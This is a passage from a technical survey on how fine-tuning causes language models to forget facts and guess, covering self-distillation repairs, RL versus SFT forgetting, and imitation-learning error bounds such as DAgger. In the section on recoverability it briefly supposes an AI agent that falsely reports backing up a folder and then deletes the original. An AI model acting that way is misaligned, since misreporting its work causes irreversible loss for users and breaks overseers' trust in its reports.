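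The model forgets that Milan is in Italy when the accumulated pushes exceed the margin by which Italy was ahead. Forgetting should therefore increase with the number of new facts, their squared overlap with the old one and the learning rate, and decrease with the margin. Smaller margins would explain why the less secure facts degraded more.

The formula is only meant to predict orderings. It assumes that keys stay fixed during training and that no two new facts share an answer, which was untrue in these experiments. It also fits the measured similarities badly if we take them literally. A million identifiers at an average similarity of 0.45 have a total squared overlap of at least 200,000, while 10,000 recombined names have at most 10,000. By the formula, the identifiers should have done more harm than the recombined names, but they did less, perhaps because raw similarity includes something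 common to all names that plays no part in recalling a fact. The experiments are therefore better evidence for interference than the formula is.

### What is left of the guessing account

Kaplan and colleagues count the invented places as evidence against a purely behavioural cause. The model was trained on the same number of ungrounded answers with both kinds of name, so if the cause were a general habit of answering without grounds, both should have done equal harm. This is a good argument about what causes the loss of old facts.

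This result does little to weaken Schulman's argument about questions the model could never answer. A model can guess the country of every unfamiliar town and still place Milan in Italy, much as Kang's models guessed blindly only when a question was unfamiliar. The model that learned a million random identifiers might name a country for any new identifier, and its accuracy on real cities wouldn't reveal this. A direct test would ask the fine-tuned models about places they had never seen and count how often they answered "I don't know".

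So both mechanisms can operate, even in the same training run. Researchers will find interference if they test only questions the model used to get right, or guessing if they test only questions it could never answer.

### Two repairs without on-policy text

If interference is the problem, a developer can try to stop the new facts from changing the model's other answers. Kaplan and colleagues did this with a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns partly from an earlier copy of itself. They trained Qwen for one pass on known facts, froze a copy, and then continued on the mixed data with an extra term in the loss:

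$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{frozen}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The extra term is a KL penalty like the one in RL, with the frozen copy as the reference model, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Held-out accuracy finished at 91%, about 2 points below its peak. The model still learned 93.4% of the unknown facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary SFT.

Four methods that restrict changes to the model's weights but not its outputs did much worse, and the best of them reached 83% on held-out facts. Constraining only the 76 tokens with the highest probability under the frozen copy at each position was also enough, whereas constraining 76 random tokens had no effect. This fits the interference account, since the danger is that a plausible wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one.

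The second repair trains only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and freezes the feed-forward layers, which hold much of a model's factual knowledge. Held-out accuracy stayed at 93%. The model learned the question format but only 1% of the unknown facts, so the repair works by preventing the model from learning new facts. It suits a developer who wants to teach a style or format. In the two larger models, training the whole attention block still caused forgetting, so the researchers had to train only one of its weight matrices.

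Both repairs also worked on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, where the damage was smaller. Under SFT, accuracy on held-out facts rose from 82% to 87% and then fell to 79.5%. Self-distillation finished at 85% and attention-only training at 86%. The test had only 229 questions, so a difference of a point or two means little.

Both repairs train on a fixed dataset, not on text the model writes during training. The dataset supplies the targets, and the self-distillation penalty applies to the same text. Repairing this kind of damage therefore does not require on-policy data.

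### Why on-policy updates tend to disturb less

RL often limits the change in a model's outputs even when the training objective doesn't require it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of Qwen 2.5 3B on maths, science questions or tool use, some with SFT and some with GRPO, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. At similar accuracy on the new task, the RL models had lost almost no performance on those benchmarks, while the SFT models had lost a good deal, especially after training on maths. GRPO ran without its usual KL penalty, so the penalty can't have protected the old abilities.

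Their explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and RL finds one close to where the model started. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly half the time, gives correct answer A 40% of the time and gives correct answer B, an equally good wording, 10% of the time. If we sample from it and keep only the correct answers, the resulting distribution is

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)\,R(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,R(y')}$$

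where $p$ is the original distribution and $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. That gives 80% A and 20% B. Shenfeld and colleagues show that, of all distributions that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original, here $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. An annotator who always writes B gives the model a target that is just as correct, but at a divergence of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$.

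They extend the result to a full run of RL, under idealised conditions that neural networks don't strictly meet. They tested the idea on a small image network that had to respond to a handwritten digit with any digit that was also odd or also even. For a 4, both 4 and 0 were correct. RL lets the network keep whichever correct answer it already tends to give, whereas arbitrary supervised labels may force it to switch. Across training methods, the KL divergence from the original network on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models.

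SFT caused less forgetting than RL when the researchers trained the image network on the correct labels closest to its original outputs. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network did about as well as RL. A supervised loss can therefore cause as little forgetting as RL if someone supplies targets close to the network's original outputs. RL's advantage is that it finds such targets by itself.

This argument is about preventing the loss of facts, because RL that begins after SFT starts from the damaged model, and staying close to that model doesn't bring lost facts back. Later on-policy training may still restore some of what SFT removed if it has another target, such as the pre-SFT model's outputs.

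### Separating on-policy text from the penalty and the reward

RL differs from SFT in several ways, and later experiments tried to isolate the one that protects old knowledge. *RL's Razor* had already ruled out learning from wrong answers as the explanation. A model trained only on its own current correct answers forgot roughly as little as one trained with GRPO. A model trained on text from another source, with wrong answers added as negative examples, forgot roughly as much as one trained with SFT.

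*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports similar comparisons on Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. When Llama 3.1 8B learned MMLU questions from a larger model's answers, it gained 11.1 points on MMLU but lost an average of 38.5 points on other tasks. Training it with GRPO raised its MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks. REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm without GRPO's advantage calculation, raised it by 8.6 points, also without loss. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO changed little, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions.

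In the same study, SFT on correct answers sampled once from the initial model still caused heavy forgetting. Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on MMLU, compared with 28.9 when trained on the larger model's answers. In Qwen models, sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most or all of the excess forgetting.

This fits poorly with the simplest version of the KL argument. Correct answers sampled from the initial model come from the distribution that is supposed to be closest to it, so SFT on them should be nearly harmless. But the trained model still moved far from its starting point, perhaps because it overfitted to the few samples for each question. KL divergence also doesn't fully predict forgetting. Across all their runs, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a small experiment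 in which SFT and on-policy distillation moved a model almost equally far by a different measure, but the model retained 83% of its earlier performance after SFT and 95% after distillation.

In the RL runs, and in SFT on the model's own answers, a reward or a correctness check determined which answers were reinforced. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs neither, in which the same model acts as student and teacher. The student is given only the question and writes an answer. The teacher also gets an expert's demonstration in its prompt, and the student learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities along the answer the student wrote. The text is therefore on-policy, but the information comes from demonstrations, as in SFT.

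The method taught Qwen 2.5 7B new skills with little loss of old abilities, while SFT caused substantial forgetting. This may be partly because the method's teacher stays closer to the original model. On a tool-use task, the teacher's outputs had a KL divergence of 0.68 nats from the original model's, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT. The method also worked for new facts. After training on questions about natural disasters of 2025, the SFT model got every detail right in 80% of answers and the on-policy model in 89%. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 80% and 98%. However, the forgetting tests covered only the skills, so we don't know whether learning these facts on-policy disturbed older ones less than SFT did.

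Training this way took about four times as long as SFT, and a 3-billion-parameter model did worse than with SFT because it made too little use of the demonstrations. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) proves, for a related method, that this kind of teacher can move the model further from its starting point than success on the task requires.

One side effect is itself an honesty failure. The student sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." although it had been given no text, because it copied the phrasing of a teacher that had one. This is Gao's problem of imitating someone better informed, and it persisted after the switch to on-policy training. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly removed it.

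In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) provide the strongest evidence against a special role for on-policy text. They distilled 8-billion-parameter teachers into 1-billion-parameter students, varying only the source of the training text, the direction of the KL divergence in the loss, and the learning rate. They repeated the work with a Qwen pair of similar size. At the lower learning rate, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. The source of the text made little difference, and in a finer comparison on an arithmetic task, the off-policy students usually forgot slightly less.

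With the loss that penalises a student for missing the teacher's likely tokens, accuracy on the new task was 71 to 73% regardless of the learning rate or who wrote the text. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that models trained with SFT at a low learning rate forgot less but also learned less. One possible reason is that distillation gives the student the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, while SFT gives it one token to copy. Kaplan's self-distillation, which also used full probabilities, also protected old facts when the text was off-policy.

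Piskorz and colleagues tested small student models, mostly on answers of around 100 tokens, and didn't compare distillation with RL. On-policy text did help their students on harder versions of the arithmetic puzzle. Still, their result makes it hard to attribute all of RL's advantage to on-policy text. Sampling from the current model seems to be a fairly dependable way to keep changes small, but carefully choosing the targets and learning rate can do the same.

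### What a fine-tuned model still represents

A model can hold a fact and fail to recall it, so some facts that fine-tuning seems to erase may still be stored. Kaplan and colleagues allow that interference may disrupt access to a fact without erasing it. For honesty, it also matters whether the model can still tell which questions it can't answer.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* that a fine-tuned model can still recognize unanswerable questions even when it no longer declines them. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and the model then answered many unanswerable questions it should have declined. They trained simple probes on the original model's activations to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and the same probes still worked well on the fine-tuned model. About 60 training steps on examples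 that included "I don't know" also restored much of the lost honesty, which would be surprising if the model had to relearn the distinction from scratch.

The repair method needs no further training. It estimates which neurons matter most for declining unanswerable questions and least for the new task, restores their values from before fine-tuning, and adds a correction so that they work with the rest of the network. This changes about 20% of the parameters and uses 256 examples. Averaged over five honesty benchmarks, the gap between the model's refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions grew from 31 to 43 percentage points. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell slightly, from 30.65% to 30.30%.

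Shi and colleagues report recovering about a third of the lost honesty across their experiments. The recovery may depend less on finding special "honesty neurons" than they suggest, because restoring randomly chosen neurons with the same correction produced about two thirds of the improvement in detecting unanswerable questions. Still, if restoring some old weights helps at all, at least part of the failure lies in how the model expresses its uncertainty, and a developer can repair that part without on-policy text.

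Most of these benchmarks use questions that nobody could answer, such as questions with false premises or about things that don't exist. Recognising such questions is easier than recognising a gap in one's own knowledge. Fine-tuning made most of Fu's models worse at judging their own knowledge of ordinary facts. The models gave these judgments in words, so a usable internal signal might have survived in them too.

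Interference is a harder problem for any such signal. Milan is still a familiar name after training on Bergadena has led the model to place Milan in Greece. A model whose confidence depends on how familiar the subject is would probably still answer confidently, and making it say "I don't know" more readily wouldn't help.

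## Classical bounds on compounding error in imitation learning

Guessing and interference explain how a model produces a single false statement. Compounding error is about what happens next, when the model has to continue from a false statement that no annotator would have written. Robotics researchers met the same problem in 1988, when Dean Pomerleau trained ALVINN, a neural network, to steer a vehicle by imitating a human driver. *Imitation learning* (Chi, 2023) quotes Pomerleau's warning that the network might stray from the centre of the road when driving for itself, and needed to be ready to steer back. Recordings of good driving contain few examples of steering back, because good drivers rarely stray.

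In imitation learning, covariate shift arises because the learner trains on situations the expert gets into, but then has to act in situations created by its own actions. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that, in the worst case, the loss from imitation grows with the square of the number of steps.

### Where the square comes from

Suppose a task has $H$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of following policy $\pi$. The expert's policy is $\pi^*$. A cloned policy disagrees with the expert with probability

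$$\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\pi(s) \neq \pi^*(s)\}\big]$$

where $d_{\pi^*}$ is the distribution of states the expert visits. A developer can estimate $\varepsilon$ by testing the policy on demonstrations held back from training. To keep the sum simple, assume that the probability is the same at every step.

Until its first error, the learner has acted exactly as the expert would have, so it is still in the kind of state it trained on. The probability that the first error comes at step $h$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon$.

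After that error, the demonstrations may offer no guidance. As Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, point out, cloning guarantees that the learner resembles the expert only in states the expert visits. The worst case is a cost of 1 at every remaining step, or $H-h+1$ in total if we include the error itself. Multiplying this cost by the probability, and adding up all the places where the first error could come, gives

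$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{h=1}^{H} \varepsilon\,(H-h+1) \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2} \;\le\; H^2\varepsilon$$

The looser bound on the right is the published one, and it also holds when errors cluster at particular steps. In their Carnegie Mellon lecture notes, *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025) count only the steps after the error and get $\varepsilon H(H-1)/2$, which is also quadratic in $H$.

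### A task that reaches the bound

Three states are enough to make the loss as large as the bound allows. The learner starts at a fork. The correct turn leads to a road, where driving adds nothing to the loss. The wrong turn adds 1 and leads to a ditch, where every step adds 1. One particular action gets the learner out of the ditch, but the expert never demonstrates it because the expert never ends up there.

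Suppose the learner takes the wrong turn with probability $\varepsilon H$ and copies the expert perfectly on the road. The fork is one of the expert's $H$ steps, so the average error rate is still $\varepsilon$. The data contain no examples of what to do in the ditch. If the learner does the wrong thing there, it stays until the end and loses $H$ steps, so its expected loss is $\varepsilon H \times H = H^2\varepsilon$. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the learner takes the wrong turn 10% of the time and loses 10 steps on average. More demonstrations might make the wrong turn rarer, but they would still contain no examples of getting out of the ditch.

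Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general cost in an example of this kind as $(1-\varepsilon H)J(\pi^*) + H^2\varepsilon$. They also describe an example by Kääriäinen (2006) that is closer to text generation. A model predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. In training the previous item is always correct, but in use it is the model's own prediction. The expected number of mistakes is

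$$\frac{H}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{H+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

This formula applies, for instance, when each symbol in a string of zeros and ones should repeat the one before it, but the model writes the opposite symbol with probability $\varepsilon$. After a slip, every symbol is wrong until another slip flips them back. For 100 symbols and an error rate of 0.001, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes, compared with only 0.1 in a test that always supplies the correct previous symbol.

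### One error in a thousand steps

How much compounding matters depends heavily on task length. The table compares two learners that each make an error with probability 0.001 per step. One corrects every error immediately, so it loses only one step per error. The other never corrects an error, so it loses every step from its first error onwards.

| Steps in the task | Chance of at least one error | Expected loss, errors undone at once | Expected loss, errors never undone |
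|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 | 368 |

At 100 steps the difference is a factor of nearly 50. The sum in the derivation gives 5.05 instead of 4.9 because it slightly overstates the chance that the first error comes late. At 1,000 steps the published bound is uninformative, since $H^2\varepsilon$ is 1,000 and no policy can lose more than that.

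At one step the two learners do equally badly, so the bound does not explain why a model gives a false one-step answer. The user wrote the prompt, so the model's own errors have not yet affected its input, and a wrong answer must have some other cause. Even for a birthday of three tokens, the loss is about $6\varepsilon$ if errors are never undone and $3\varepsilon$ if they are undone at once, so compounding can at most double the loss that would occur without it.

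Agarwal and colleagues also express the bound in terms of the number of demonstrations. Their error bound for cloning grows with the square of the effective horizon and shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so a task twice as long needs 16 times as many demonstrations for the same guarantee. A learner that also has a model of how each action changes the state needs only four times as many, because it can compare the states its own policy would reach with those the expert reached. A language model meets this condition, since writing a token just adds it to the text. However, the algorithm behind this second guarantee would take far too much computation to run on a large problem.

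These are all worst-case results, and later analyses using the log loss, which SFT minimises, narrow the gap between cloning and interaction. The worst case also assumes that the learner cannot recover from a mistake. Pretraining data includes many examples of people making mistakes and correcting them, so a pretrained language model may recover better than a learner that has only seen error-free demonstrations.

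### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

The learner can reach states the expert never showed it. One remedy is to let it reach them during training and ask the expert what to do there. The simplest version, forward training, uses a separate policy for each step. The first policy learns the expert's opening action. The learner then acts using this policy, the expert says what to do in the resulting states, and the second policy learns from those answers. Each policy therefore trains on the states it will face. But a task of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 policies, trained one after another.

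Ross and colleagues avoided this with DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which trains a single policy in rounds:

1. Record the expert performing the task, and train a first policy on the recording.
2. Let the current policy perform the task, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action to take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far, and train a new policy on the whole set.
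5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep whichever policy does best on a validation test.

The expert can also take some of the steps in early rounds, which helps when a poor policy would otherwise get stuck and fill the dataset with near-identical states.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. A person demonstrated the steering, and a simple linear model learned it from the screen image. With ordinary cloning, more demonstration laps did not improve the driving, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed a recovery. After 15 rounds of DAgger, at one lap per round, the kart no longer fell off.

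In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned policy often left Mario pressed against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from a good distance away, so its data had no examples of getting over an obstacle from right beside it. DAgger's early policies got stuck in the same places, but DAgger recorded what the expert would do there, and later policies learned to get free. The best version travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

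The gain was much smaller in the experiment most like text, which involved reading handwritten words one letter at a time. A model that looked at each letter in isolation read 82% of characters correctly. Adding the previous letter as an input, with the correct letter always supplied in training, raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. Ross and colleagues note that the model's earlier predictions affected only a small part of its input. Even after misreading one letter, it still had a picture of the next. By analogy, errors should compound less when a language model summarises a document it has been given than when it writes a long biography from memory.

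### Why the rounds settle down

Each new policy in DAgger reaches new states, so the learner could in principle keep fixing old mistakes while making new ones. Ross and colleagues rule this out by treating the rounds as an online learning problem, where a learner must commit to a choice before finding out how it will be scored.

In round $i$, the learner chooses a policy $\pi_i$. Its loss, $\ell_i(\pi_i)$, is how often it disagrees with the expert in the states that $\pi_i$ reaches. Regret is the learner's average loss over all rounds minus the average loss of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Training on all the data so far has this property under certain conditions. Each new round makes up a smaller share of the data, so the policy changes less and less, and the states it reaches next look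 increasingly like those already in the dataset.

Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the average loss of that best single policy over $N$ rounds, and $\gamma_N$ the regret. If the expert takes over only in the first round, then, apart from a small correction for that round,

$$\min_i \ell_i(\pi_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i) \;\le\; \varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$$

The first inequality holds because the minimum of a set of numbers cannot exceed their average. So at least one of the policies rarely disagrees with the expert in the states it reaches by itself, as long as some policy in the learner's model class can imitate the expert across all the collected states. Cloning doesn't guarantee this, because it measures disagreement only in the states the expert reaches.

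The proof requires a strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, or some other no-regret learner. The linear models in these experiments meet this requirement, but the training loss of a large neural network does not, so the argument can suggest what to expect from language models but can't guarantee it.

We still have to turn rare disagreement into low cost. Imagine that the learner acts for the first $h$ steps and the expert finishes the task. Now let the learner act for one step more. If it agrees with the expert at that step, nothing changes. If it disagrees, the extra cost is at most

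$$\mu = \max_{h,s,a}\,\big[\,Q^{*}_h(s,a) - Q^{*}_h(s,\pi^*(s))\,\big]$$

where $Q^{*}_h(s,a)$ is the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ and letting the expert act from then on. This is recoverability: the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Replacing the expert with the learner one step at a time, until the learner does the whole task, gives

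$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \mu H \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the rate of disagreement in the learner's own states. For DAgger, Ross and colleagues prove a bound of $\mu H\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $\mu H$.

The $\varepsilon$ in this bound differs from the one in the cloning bound and may be larger. The learner must now handle the states its own mistakes lead to as well as those the expert visits, and a small model may do worse overall as a result. But if both rates are 0.001 over 100 steps, cloning can lose up to 10 steps, while DAgger's main term is 0.1 when $\mu$ is 1, 0.5 when $\mu$ is 5, and 10 when $\mu$ is 100.

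### When a false statement can be taken back

Duisterhof and colleagues compare walking across a flat field with walking along a mountain ridge. A walker may misstep equally often in both places, but on the ridge a single misstep can be fatal. The same difference appears in the ditch example. An expert who takes over after the wrong turn needs one step to get out, so $\mu$ is 2. If the ditch had no exit, the cloned policy would behave exactly as before, but $\mu$ would be $H$, and asking the expert what to do in the ditch would be useless.

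The theory applies fairly directly to language. *Efficient Interactive Learning* (Swamy, 2026) treats a robot's motor command and a language model's token as the same kind of decision. But the token is an awkward unit for honesty, because a model can differ from the expert harmlessly, such as by writing "film" where an annotator would have written "movie". Agarwal and colleagues suggest a better unit in their example of a conversational agent, where the state is the transcript so far and the action is the next statement.

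Suppose a model writes an answer of 40 statements, departs from an honest expert 1% of the time, and adds 1 to the loss with each misleading statement. Under cloning, the worst-case loss is $40^2 \times 0.01 = 16$ statements. If the expert could retract any false statement in the next sentence, one error would add at most about 2 to the loss, counting the false statement and the sentence retracting it. Assuming the same error rate, the interactive bound is then $2 \times 40 \times 0.01 = 0.8$ statements.

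Recoverability depends on what an expert could do after the error, not on what the model tends to do. Yang and Jia's models retracted only a minority of their wrong answers, although nothing prevented them from doing so in the next sentence. Interaction can help most in cases like this, where the error has a low $\mu$ but the learner doesn't correct it. Yang and Jia's remedy looks a lot like a single round of DAgger, because the training targets were continuations of the model's own answers.

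A retraction doesn't always undo the damage. An AI agent might report that it has backed up a folder when it hasn't, and then delete the original. It can confess in the next message, but the files are gone. A user may also act on a false statement about a drug dose before the correction arrives. If everything of value in the task depended on those files or that dose, $\mu$ approaches $H$ and DAgger's bound is no better than cloning's. The learner then has to avoid the error, because practice at recovering from it won't help.

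Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, note that recoverability often fails in settings where mistakes are dangerous. Their alternative lets the learner act until its next action would cost more than some threshold $p$, at which point the expert takes over. The learner trains on the steps where the expert stepped in. They bound the loss by

$$pH + \delta\varepsilon H^2$$

where $\delta$ is the share of steps at which the expert has to intervene. The first term pays for the small errors that the expert lets pass. The second still contains $H^2$, but it can be small if serious errors are rare. With $p = 0$ the expert corrects every costly error, and in the extreme case where that means acting at every step, the method turns back into cloning. For a language agent, this would mean letting an awkward sentence stand but stopping the false report before the deletion. Of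 course, somebody has to recognise the false report in time.

### What the expert would have to know

DAgger assumes that the expert can name the right action in any state the learner reaches, which is a strong assumption even in robotics. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, observe that some tasks are too complex for people to demonstrate the best action. Liu and colleagues add that people give worse labels when they are not in control, because they don't feel the effects of the actions they recommend. An annotator who has to continue someone else's partly wrong answer may face a similar difficulty.

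Honesty adds a harder requirement, which is that the labels must fit what the model knows. In the Mario experiment, the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, while the learner saw only features of the screen. This worked, presumably because the screen showed most of what mattered. In Schulman's example of the Han Solo film, the missing information is the answer itself. If the model begins "The spin-off film is called" and the annotator continues with "Solo", training on that label still teaches the model to guess, even though the model wrote the text before it.

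More rounds wouldn't fix this. If the model's best guess on unknown questions is right 5% of the time, it will disagree with the annotator on 95% of them in every round, unless it memorises the answers one by one. In the theory's terms, the problem is misspecified. The expert's policy depends on facts the learner doesn't have, so no setting of the learner's parameters can reproduce it on new questions. The average loss of the best policy, $\varepsilon_N$, therefore stays high, and a bound proportional to it is weak.

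An expert in honesty would need to give a different label:

$$a^{*}(s, K_\theta) = \begin{cases} \text{state the answer} & \text{if } K_\theta \text{ contains it} \\ \text{say "I don't know"} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$K_\theta$ is what the model with parameters $\theta$ knows. If the model has already made a claim without grounds, the right label is to withdraw it or admit that it was a guess. An annotator can't tell from the text alone whether the model was guessing. If one of DeepSeek-V3's three guesses at Kalai's birthday had been correct, an annotator with a reference book would have left it uncorrected, even though it was also a guess. To label it properly, the annotator would first have to test what the model knows, as Gekhman and colleagues did.

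Labels of this kind also conflict with DAgger's practice of keeping all its old data. DAgger can reuse a label from the first round because the right way to steer out of a ditch stays the same as the driver improves. But the right answer to "Do you know this?" depends on what the model currently knows, which is why Fu and colleagues had to take fresh labels from the updated model. The no-regret argument compares the learner with the best fixed policy under a fixed expert, so it doesn't cover this case. A developer could question the updated model again after every round and relabel the stored examples. That would keep the labels accurate, but it would mean checking the whole dataset each time, and the proof would need a new argument for an expert whose labels change with the learner.

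## When interaction with the expert helps and when it does not

The ditch example, in which cloning loses $H^2\varepsilon$ steps, and Ross and Bagnell's three-state example both take the error rate $\varepsilon$ as given. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out that a learner with a single demonstration to copy loses nothing on the three-state example. We need to start from the amount of data instead to find out how much an imitator must lose and whether asking the expert would help.

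### What a lookup table gains by asking

Rajaraman and colleagues studied a learner that stores a separate action for every state at every step, like a lookup table. Given $N$ demonstrations by a deterministic expert, in a task with $\lvert S\rvert$ states and $H$ steps, cloning loses at most about $\lvert S\rvert H^2/N$ on average. Other learners, such as DAgger, instead act for $N$ episodes themselves and can ask the expert what to do in every state they visit. In the worst case, none of them can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

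Some states are too rare to appear in $N$ episodes, whoever is acting. When the learner later reaches one, it has no information about what the expert would do or where each action leads, so it has to choose arbitrarily. Rajaraman and colleagues constructed a task in which the damage from such choices continues into later steps.

Interaction with the expert helps when errors are recoverable. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reports that Rajaraman and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for the same kind of learner, interaction can reduce the dependence on task length $H$ from $H^2$ to $\mu H$, where $\mu$ is the most that one error can reduce the total reward. For a 100-step task with $\mu = 2$, the factor falls from 10,000 to 200.

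Knowing where each action leads also helps, even if the learner can't consult the expert. For this case, Rajaraman and colleagues designed an algorithm that copies the expert in states the demonstrations cover, and elsewhere looks for the behaviour that best matches the expert's record. It reduces the $H^2$ in the bound to $H^{3/2}$, which at 100 steps is 1,000 instead of 10,000. In text generation, the result of each action is always known, but the bound still grows with the number of states. Every possible opening of a text is a separate state, so the bound guarantees nothing for any realistic amount of data.

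### Why cloning can avoid the quadratic penalty

Unlike a lookup table, a language model uses the same weights to choose every token, so what it learns from the fifth token of a demonstration can change how it writes the five-hundredth. Foster and colleagues analysed learners that share weights in this way and are trained with the log loss that SFT uses.

Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the learner can represent, $n$ the number of demonstrations and $R$ the most that a whole episode can cost. Foster and colleagues assume that the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state, and realizable, meaning that $\Pi$ contains its policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the cloned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

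$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\ln(2\lvert\Pi\rvert/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon $H$ affects the bound only through $R$. If the loss at each step can be as high as 1, then $R=H$ and the bound grows in proportion to the length of the task. For example, with a million possible policies and 10,000 demonstrations of 100 steps each, the cloned policy's total loss is at most 1.4 with 95% probability. Doubling the length of the task doubles this bound to 2.8, whereas the classical bound would quadruple.

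The proof uses whole episodes instead of single steps. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in an episode. Until their first disagreement, they take the same actions and reach the same states. Therefore $\rho$ is the same whether we measure it on the expert's episodes, which the learner trained on, or on the learner's own, and covariate shift does not affect the calculation. An episode with no disagreement adds no loss relative to the expert, and an episode with one adds at most $R$, so the expected loss is at most $R\rho$.

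We still need to show that cloning makes $\rho$ small. The log losses at each step of a demonstration add up to the log loss of the whole demonstration. Cloning with this loss is therefore maximum likelihood estimation on complete episodes, and standard theory bounds its error by a multiple of $\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$, regardless of episode length.

The older argument bounded the error rate per step by the same quantity, $\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$, but allowed for the worst case, in which each bad episode contains only one error and the share of bad episodes is therefore $H$ times the error rate per step. Foster and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, errors as common as the older bound permits must be bunched together in a few episodes, so this worst case can't occur.

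Their rates for deterministic experts are below, without constant factors. $\Pi_h$ is the set of rules the learner can represent for step $h$ alone.

| What an episode can cost | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| At most $R$, whatever its length | $R\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $HR\ln(\max_h\lvert\Pi_h\rvert)/n$ |
| Up to 1 per step, so $R=H$ | $H\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $H^2\ln(\max_h\lvert\Pi_h\rvert)/n$ |

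Rajaraman's lookup table is in the bottom right cell, so it keeps the quadratic penalty. DAgger can help a learner with separate parameters, because its guarantee has $\mu$ where cloning's has $R$. With shared parameters, DAgger's guarantee is $\mu H\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$, which is no better than cloning's unless $\mu$, the loss from a single error, is much less than 1.

A better interactive method would face the same limit. Foster and colleagues give a task with two states, two actions and two possible experts, in which every learner must lose at least a constant times $H/n$. This holds even if the learner can question the expert and each error sets it back by at most one step. Interaction can still help in some tasks. In one of their constructions, one state reveals which expert the learner has, but the expert never visits it. Cloning and DAgger both miss this state, while a learner that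 deliberately explores can identify the expert in a few episodes.

### Annotators who would write different answers

Two annotators rarely write the same paragraph, so the expert behind an SFT dataset is stochastic. The guarantee for a stochastic expert is weaker:

$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert}{n}} \;+\; R\ln n\,\frac{\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert}{n}$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's own random choices change the expected cost. It can be as large as $H^2$ when each step costs up to 1. In that case, a task ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many demonstrations, while a deterministic expert would require only ten times as many. Interaction doesn't remove this penalty in general, since the matching lower bound also covers learners that can ask the expert questions. The penalty disappears if no single action can raise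 or lower the expected cost by more than a constant.

For text, much of the variation between annotators may be harmless. A choice between two equally good wordings adds nothing to $\sigma^2$. But it would increase if some annotators looked up every claim while others guessed, because the quality of an answer would then depend on who wrote it.

### What happened when the tasks got longer

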